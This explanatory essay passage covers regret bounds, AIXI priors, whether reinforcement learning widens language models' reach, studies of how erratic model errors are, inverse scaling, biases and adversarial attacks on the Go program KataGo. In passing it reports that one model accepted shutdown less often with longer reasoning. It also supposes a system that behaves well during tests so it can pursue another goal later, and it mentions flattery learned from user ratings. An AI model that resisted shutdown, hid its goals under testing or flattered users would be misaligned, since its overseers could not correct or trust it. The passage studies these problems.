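If two creams' success rates differ by ten percentage points, splitting 2,000 trials evenly between them leaves less than a one in 20,000 chance of choosing the worse one. Doubling the number of trials squares that bound, to less than one in 400 million. A learner whose running regret grows only logarithmically can't improve this fast on every problem with three or more options. In the hard cases, doubling the trials reduces the theorem's lower bound on simple regret only by a fixed factor, because a learner that rarely tries an option has a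 fair chance of seeing it fail every time, even if it is the best. The theorem matters mainly when there are many trials. Bubeck and colleagues found that with a small or moderate number, methods designed for low running regret can also make the better final choice.

Low average regret can also hide rare disasters. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms that achieve the Lai-Robbins minimum. For many kinds of payout, including normally distributed ones, the chance that regret exceeds a large amount x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a loss ten times larger is only about ten times less likely. Success-or-failure payouts are somewhat safer. For a standard algorithm and success rates of 50 and 60 percent, the chance falls as x to the power −1.32 under their formula, so a tenfold loss is about 21 times less likely.

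These disasters happen the same way as the greedy learner's mistake. The best arm has a run of bad luck early on, and the learner then tries it too rarely to correct its estimate. Only about ln T unusually poor results from the best arm are enough to keep the learner wrong for most of T rounds. Overrating a bad arm for that long would take a number of unusually good results proportional to T, which is far less likely.

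The algorithms are also sensitive to their assumptions. If the best arm's payouts vary more than the designer allowed for, average regret can grow as a power of T instead of as the logarithm of T. More exploration helps with both problems. Doubling exploration changes the chance of a loss greater than a large value x from about 1/x to about 1/x², but raises average regret. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) extends upper bounds on these rare losses to broader classes of payouts.

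### An ideal agent that never explores

In a bandit problem, a bad pick wastes one round, and the learner can always switch back. Some real choices are irreversible, and a learner that expects such a choice to be harmful may have no safe way to test that expectation.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict the consequences of its actions, giving some weight to every computable environment, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that a bad prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any routine indefinitely.

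The construction starts from an ordinary prior and adds a "hell" hypothesis with a very high weight. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but any deviation brings zero reward forever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent is 99 percent sure of the hell hypothesis. Deviating then has an expected value of at most about 0.01, even if it would earn the full reward under every other hypothesis, so the agent keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

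Experience can't correct this belief, because both hypotheses make the same predictions for an agent that follows the routine. The earlier prior, which favored a million 1s followed by 0s, was less harmful because the next 1 refuted that hypothesis whatever the prediction had been. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may stay wrong about the results of other actions.

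Nobody would choose such a prior, but the theorem shows that giving every possibility some weight does not guarantee that an agent will eventually act well. Leike and Hutter note that added exploration alleviates the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. Sooner or later, the agent will act on the 1 percent hypothesis and either discover that nothing terrible happens or, if hell is real, be ruined.

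### Does reinforcement learning narrow what language models can solve?

Developers of language models face a version of the greedy learner's problem when they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. So the model learns only from attempts it already makes. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

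Pass@k, a common measure, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 16 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent because failures on the second problem have become systematic.

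Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while success in 256 attempts fell.

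With so many attempts, a base model might reach some correct answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did increase the range of problems it could solve. Distillation gives the model examples that it might never have produced on its own.

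Other papers soon reported real gains. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to solve mazes shown as pictures. On mazes with two turns, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model succeeded about 10 percent of the time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the range of solvable problems may first shrink and then, if training continues long enough, expand as the model tries less likely approaches.

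Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in the number of problems a model can solve can hide new abilities. When they trained a model with 7 billion parameters, it became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, single-attempt success on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while success in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

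They attribute this to training mostly on the wrong problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can't widen the range of problems it can solve. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which meant pushing the model away from its wrong answers, success in 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised that success rate from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. The method was also somewhat less accurate on single attempts than standard training.

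Claims about newly solvable problems need some caution, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from and split the change in single-attempt success into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by sampling more answers or examining the solutions, and 3.5 percent of these apparent gains held up.

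Training still made the models more reliable, with the trained model answering physics problems correctly more often in all 16 cases where the starting model usually had enough room to finish its answer. Yang's starting models had already learned from stronger ones through distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities they already have. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the internal changes were small and mostly related to formatting, and that directly adjusting those features reproduced about 80 percent of the improvement. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside exploration, this kind of training mainly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already produce.

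These results don't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues point out that game-playing programs trained this way have discovered new strategies and surpassed people, and they suggest that language models may need better exploration or more interaction with an environment. The comparisons also used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to this dispute depends on the base model. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, training can make them more frequent. A model may also have all the necessary skills but fail to combine them, or it may lack some of the skills. Qu expects each case to need a different kind of training. This could explain why the maze experiment found large gains and Yang found small ones, but Qu has so far studied the idea only with artificial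 tasks and three small models.

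## As AI models improve, do their failures become consistent or erratic?

Running an AI model ten times on the same problem can expose errors that change from run to run, but not an error that occurs all ten times. Many arguments about the danger of superhuman systems concern consistent failure, in which a very capable system steadily pursues a goal nobody intended. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google, proposed that capable systems are more likely to fail by being a "hot mess", with actions that undermine one another and serve no particular goal.

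His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organizations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how coherently they behave. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and the survey's description of it combined two different things: how well an entity's behaviour fits a single goal, and how little the entity undermines itself. A thermostat's behaviour fits a single goal better than a person's does, mainly because a thermostat does so little. Critics argued that incoherent systems can still be dangerous. The US Congress ranked among the least coherent organizations in the survey, but it would still be dangerous if it could achieve almost anything it wanted.

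### Measuring how erratic errors are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into squared bias and variance, as in the decomposition used for the metal bar. There, the variance came from training a learner on different samples. Here, the model is fixed, and its answers vary because it generates text with some randomness. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers also varied the examples in the prompt. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

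variance / (squared bias + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time.

In programming tasks, for example, passing an automatic test counts as 1 and failing it counts as 0. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. A model that never passes the test therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

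For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses logarithmic loss instead of squared error and defines the model's average answer as a geometric mean of its probabilities.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all available by the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA), answering questions on 57 school and university subjects (MMLU), fixing 500 real software faults (SWE-bench Verified), and answering safety questions, such as how the models would feel about being switched off.

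The study's most robust result is that, in all of these settings, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Squared bias rose too, but variance rose faster.

Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions into five groups by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions but higher on the hardest. Both bias and variance shrank with size, but on hard questions variance shrank much more slowly. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the groups and rose slightly in the hardest. In Meta's Llama 3 family, it did not rise in any group.

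Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking short steps downhill. As the networks got larger, squared bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably. However, these networks always chose the most probable next digit, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical. The variance measures how errors differed between starting points, so a network that made the same error every time it ran from a given start could still count as erratic.

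The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, averaging E answers reduced the variance to 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. If variance makes up half the error of a single answer, averaging 32 answers reduces its share to 3 percent but leaves slightly more than half of the original error. Averaging is also of little use to an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, with other attempts.

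### A ratio that rises with accuracy

The most common objection was that error-incoherence doesn't measure how many errors a system makes. A model that passes a test 999 times in a thousand has an error-incoherence of 0.999, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. Critics complained that calling the first model "incoherent" would mislead readers.

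The researchers replied that they were studying the nature of errors, not their frequency, but they accepted the complaint about wording. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* had said that the longer models spend reasoning and acting, "the more incoherent they become". The revised account by Hägele and colleagues says instead that the models' errors become more incoherent, and it describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent".

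A later reanalysis suggests that the problem goes beyond wording. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, invented some sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code:

| How the nine answers were split | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
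| Four right, three giving one wrong answer and two the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

This happens because the geometric mean multiplies probabilities across runs. An option that a run did not choose has a probability close to zero in that run, so the most frequent answer gets nearly all the weight. If that answer is right, the bias almost disappears and nearly all the error counts as variance, even if the model was right only four times in nine.

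Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gets six questions right eight times in ten, and gives the same wrong answer every time to the other four. Twelve answers differ from the usual one and 52 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 23 percent. A larger model gets nine questions right nine times in ten, and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. Nine answers differ from the usual one and 19 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 47 percent. The larger model's error-incoherence is about twice as high, even though it is more accurate and more consistent.

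Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are more erratic on hard questions. It does not explain the result about long reasoning, because models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the ratio.

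### Does long reasoning cause erratic errors?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain both the longer reasoning and the more scattered answers. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared the shorter half of the runs on each question with the longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

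One critic argued that, for many questions, a short argument can defend only one or two answers, while a long one can defend several. This property of the questions would make short runs agree with one another more often than long runs do, even if long reasoning did not cause models to make mistakes.

The experiments with reasoning budgets also suggest that longer reasoning does not itself cause incoherence. When the researchers instructed the models to reason for longer, accuracy on GPQA improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may simply mean that the model is having difficulty. An overseer could still treat unusual length as a warning, just as the scattered birthdays were a warning that DeepSeek-V3 had not learned the date.

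### From exam questions to goals

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

This conclusion goes well beyond the experiments. Systematic errors on exam questions usually come from a lack of knowledge or skill, so they should shrink as models improve. A wrong goal also causes systematic errors, but more skill might make it more harmful. One of the researchers replied that if a system's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues should differ between copies and over time. This is a fair point about goals that affect the measured results. But a system that behaved well during tests in order to pursue another goal later would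 show no bias in those tests, and its few unintentional mistakes could look erratic.

Random behaviour can also be skilful. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move with equal probability, so a perfect player looks erratic to anyone who expects one correct move. The study avoids this problem by using tasks with a fixed right answer, but many strategic situations don't have one.

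Another critic argued that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly. The critic proposed repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision and giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would point to bad values. The critic expected few to remain but did not run the tests.

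Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts: how far the model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what people wanted. The second part was negligible in their experiments, because the right answer to an exam question is exactly what people want. This is the most important limit on their findings, and they acknowledge it. If a company trains an assistant to maximize users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly, the assistant will flatter more reliably as training improves, and its error-incoherence will approach zero. The researchers therefore recommend more work on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers intended.

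### Newer models

The models in the study are now several generations old. No one appears to have repeated the whole study on models from late 2026, but several papers have run newer models repeatedly on the same tasks.

Graham and colleagues put 175 short questions to 16 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, and collected 20 answers to each. They chose questions on which a sensible respondent should not waver, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another AI model sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. On average, a model held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency. They switched reasoning off or set it low for the models that had it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens on long tasks.

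Graham and colleagues also tested models that researchers had made misaligned on purpose. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. When the team asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible kinds of answer. Another, trained on biographical details that match Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" These models behave badly without a stable character or goal, so they may be poor stand-ins for a system that consistently pursues a bad goal. In two related models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency.

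Open-ended work produces much more variation. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) asked models to find the main themes in a set of customer comments, and scored how poorly the themes from different runs matched, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.55 with 100 comments and 0.73 with 5,000. Not all of this variation is error, since there may be many reasonable ways to group 5,000 comments. But a manager who reads the report from only one run can't tell how different the next one might be.

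Task length also affects how consistent a model's results are. In the simulated physical tasks of *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), models from the GPT-5 family succeeded 93 percent of the time on short tasks, falling to 41, 26 and then 7 percent as the tasks grew longer. Results varied most between runs at the two middle lengths, partly because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and this is largest when p is one half. A model therefore looks erratic on tasks near the limit of its ability and consistent on much easier or harder ones. A better model would then still be erratic, but on longer tasks.

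The results in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in a set in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time. The paper also found that an apparent advantage of Claude Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 disappeared in a repeat test about a day later. It was unclear whether the model behind the service had changed or its results varied more than three earlier runs had suggested.

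Other experiments found errors that were mostly systematic. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four coding agents five times each on 50 SWE-bench tasks. On most tasks, either all five attempts succeeded or none did. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but on 19 tasks none of its five fixes passed the tests. These tasks account for 68 percent of its failed runs, so if we apply the error-incoherence formula to passing or failing a task, variance made up less than a third of GPT-5's error. Such failures were somewhat more common when runs were short, which fits the finding that errors in long runs are more erratic.

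Mehta calls the five failed fixes for a task nearly identical. They resemble one another far more than fixes for unrelated tasks do, but this is weak evidence for the claim, because any two attempts to repair the same fault will have a lot in common. Still, asking GPT-5 to explain the fault before editing the code raised its success rate only from 44.4 to 46 percent, so careless reading probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

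The evidence that models repeat the same mistake is stronger for some image tasks. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow tangled paths and list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong list 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model. Independent guesses would almost never agree this often, because there are so many possible lists.

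*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) goes further and describes leading models' errors on the American law school admission test as deterministic. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 got 97.4 percent right, and a majority vote over five attempts didn't help. But that test was too small to support a general conclusion. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 errors, so most of them varied between attempts. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 percent of the larger set, compared with 35 to 45 percent for small models.

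### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Inverse scaling is when performance gets worse with more of something that normally improves it, such as model size or reasoning time. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning has this effect. In one, the user writes that they have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits they have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy dropped to between 85 and 90 percent, or to about 80 percent when the irrelevant material was computer code. The model's reasoning would reach the simple answer and then return to the distracting details.

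OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the distractions but had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. Gema and colleagues wrote one that resembles the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. It begins "In a room of n people", mentions the chance of a shared birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often tried to solve the famous problem. Adding more irrelevant sentences improved o3's accuracy, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

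A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades poorly. This shift was systematic, but it was largely corrected by showing the model a few students with their real grades, which gave it evidence it could not get by reasoning.

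Gema and colleagues built these tasks to reveal failures, so the results don't show how common inverse scaling is. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell more when models chose how long to reason than when the researchers set a budget, which again suggests that models reason longer partly because a problem is hard. The fruit-counting results are harder to explain this way, because Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning even when the researchers set the budget.

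The same paper tested how models answer questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent, and for DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed. Hägele and colleagues found that on one such question, chosen for its very high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and objecting in almost every run. A model's average answer can therefore shift while its individual answers still vary widely, so describing its behavior requires measuring both.

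Current models can benefit greatly from more reasoning. On the scientific research tasks in *SciResearch-Eval* (November 2026), the scores of the Claude 5.5 models rose steeply with the reasoning setting, while those of the older Sonnet 4.5 did not. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored poorly. The experiment did not include the kind of distractions that misled Opus 4, so it doesn't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness.

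### Do models still make human mistakes?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might also learn the systematic errors that Tversky and Kahneman documented. Early tests of GPT-3 found several of these errors. Some had weakened or vanished by the time of ChatGPT, according to the review in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). When *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models, the errors reported in earlier studies no longer appeared.

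Famous tests of bias may make models look less biased than they are, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the tests. In the standard test of anchoring, people see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many African countries there are, and their estimates drift towards the number. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave this test to models that were standing in for individual people. Google's Gemma-4-31B returned the correct number, 54, more than 99 percent of the time. A model that has learned the answer can give it without using the anchor, so the result is little evidence of how the model would respond if it had to estimate.

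Other results in that paper are more informative. If a light is red 70 percent of the time and green otherwise, always guessing red is right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess red in only about 70 percent of cases, which makes them right 58 percent of the time. Every model chose the better strategy on a problem of this type, compared with 30 percent of people. Progress was uneven, however. DeepSeek V4-Flash favoured arguments for its own side, a bias that no other model tested showed, including the earlier DeepSeek versions.

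Tests with less familiar material find more bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) used 220 scenarios written by psychologists, with many variations in wording, and found answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. *Rationality Check!* (2025) found that GPT-4o outperformed people on several reasoning tests but still tended to judge arguments by whether their conclusions were believable. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may be lower today.

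Greater ability can even come with stronger bias. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 18 human biases, in which GPT-4 was more accurate on problems with a correct answer but showed stronger human-like biases on questions of preference. Training against correct answers can remove errors that a grader can detect, but there is no such correction when people only say which response they like. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) names training on human ratings as one source of bias, since models also pick up the raters' mistakes. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to follow instructions also strengthens the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure gain compared with a probable one.

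Recent models seem less sensitive to irrelevant cues, at least on simple questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models 20 factual questions, each worded in three ways, for example with the user hoping for a yes or hoping for a no. Every model kept to a single position across all three wordings on at least 17 of the questions. One question was whether black is due on a roulette wheel after eight reds in a row. Because the test measured only consistency, a model that always wrongly answered yes would also have passed.

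## Can a system be superhuman and still have predictable weaknesses?

An overseer who knows which way a system tends to err can correct for that bias. If a program overestimates building costs by 10 percent on average, she can divide its estimates by 1.1. With a far more capable system, such corrections might seem impossible because the system would already have made them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defines epistemic efficiency in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. A system is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't predict the direction of its errors there. The system can still be wrong. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10 percent too high, because any reasoning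 we used to predict that error would be available to the superintelligence too.

Yudkowsky compares this to the share prices of large companies, which sometimes fall 10 percent in a month. Nobody can reliably predict when, because traders who foresaw a fall would sell at once and push the price down early. A company's own decisions are different. It can persist for years in a mistake that many investors recognize, because they have no way to profit from correcting it. Avoiding predictable errors therefore seems to require a process that finds and removes them, as well as intelligence.

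Suppose that in some group of cases the overseer can recognize, the truth exceeds the system's estimate by b on average. If she adds c to each of these estimates, the squared bias changes from b² to (b − c)², and the variance stays the same. If the system is efficient relative to her, b is zero in every such group, so her correction raises the average squared error by c². As long as the system reports its actual estimates, she should leave them alone, even though she knows many of them are wrong.

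Whether a system is efficient depends on what the observer knows. On the metal bar, the neighbour rule's prediction at 3.4 metres was nearly a degree too warm on average. An observer can predict this error if they know that the bar gets cooler towards its ends, but not if they see only the prediction. Similarly, Yudkowsky advises ordinary chess players to assume that a modern chess program won't make any mistake they could recognize, but he doesn't extend this advice to a grandmaster with hours to think.

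A reader's comment on the Arbital entry argues that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything, because it would correct any bias it knew about and by definition predicts its own remaining errors better than people do. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, but a system could be far better than people at a task without being better at recognizing where it goes wrong. Experiments with the board game Go suggest that a program can play at a superhuman level without being efficient, although another comment claims that this is impossible in chess.

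### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

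KataGo is extremely strong in ordinary games. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start worth about 18 points and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict that copy's replies. The method requires the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its parameters.

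The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. Even at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training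 KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat. It wins only because KataGo misjudges rings. In a typical game that KataGo lost, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke the ring. In one layer of the network, a few groups of units responded very differently to the two positions, which suggests these units are involved in the misjudgement.

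The same attacker, with no further training, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People can use the strategy more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

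Someone who recognizes the ring can predict that KataGo is overestimating its chances, so KataGo is superhuman at Go without being efficient relative to an amateur who has read about the attack. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. So people's failure to predict a system's errors is weak evidence that the errors are unpredictable.

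Ordinary opponents also have little reason to test such a weakness. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), when a program leaves an endangered group undefended, human opponents are almost certain that it has a reply ready. That assumption is usually sensible, but it fails when the group is a ring.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games, even when KataGo played without search, according to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

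In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later networks that had received more of this training. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from the online summary *Beyond the Board*.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
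| May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Modified ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The table doesn't show a steady trend because the attackers differ, but more search helped KataGo against each one. The "gift" attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions, which KataGo had trained under, forbids the recapture.

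Tseng and colleagues then automated this cycle of attack and defense for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against more than 95 percent of the time. But the last attacker still won 42 percent of its games against the final version when KataGo used 65,536 visits of search per move.

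A separate attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81 percent of its games against the final version at 512 visits. It used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the defence. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, so the defence provided some protection. Human players see only slight differences between the rings these attackers use and find them equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network didn't generalize well from one variation to the next.

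The network's inductive bias was one possible cause. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbouring patches. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that it had learned a local test of whether a group is safe, which failed on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. With enough search it reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Wu pointed out in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that this attack still captures a ring.

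Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits their shared mistakes. If so, the error persists because nobody involved gains by correcting it, which is much the same reason the company's known mistake persists.

KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that provides Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. This is an improvement in ordinary analysis, and the earlier transformer was also vulnerable, so it doesn't show that the weakness has gone. The most recent published attacks appear to be from 2024, and they still worked. Tseng and colleagues think a complete repair may be possible, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing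 power. But in their repeated rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing power as the defence itself.

### A simple rule that self-play misses

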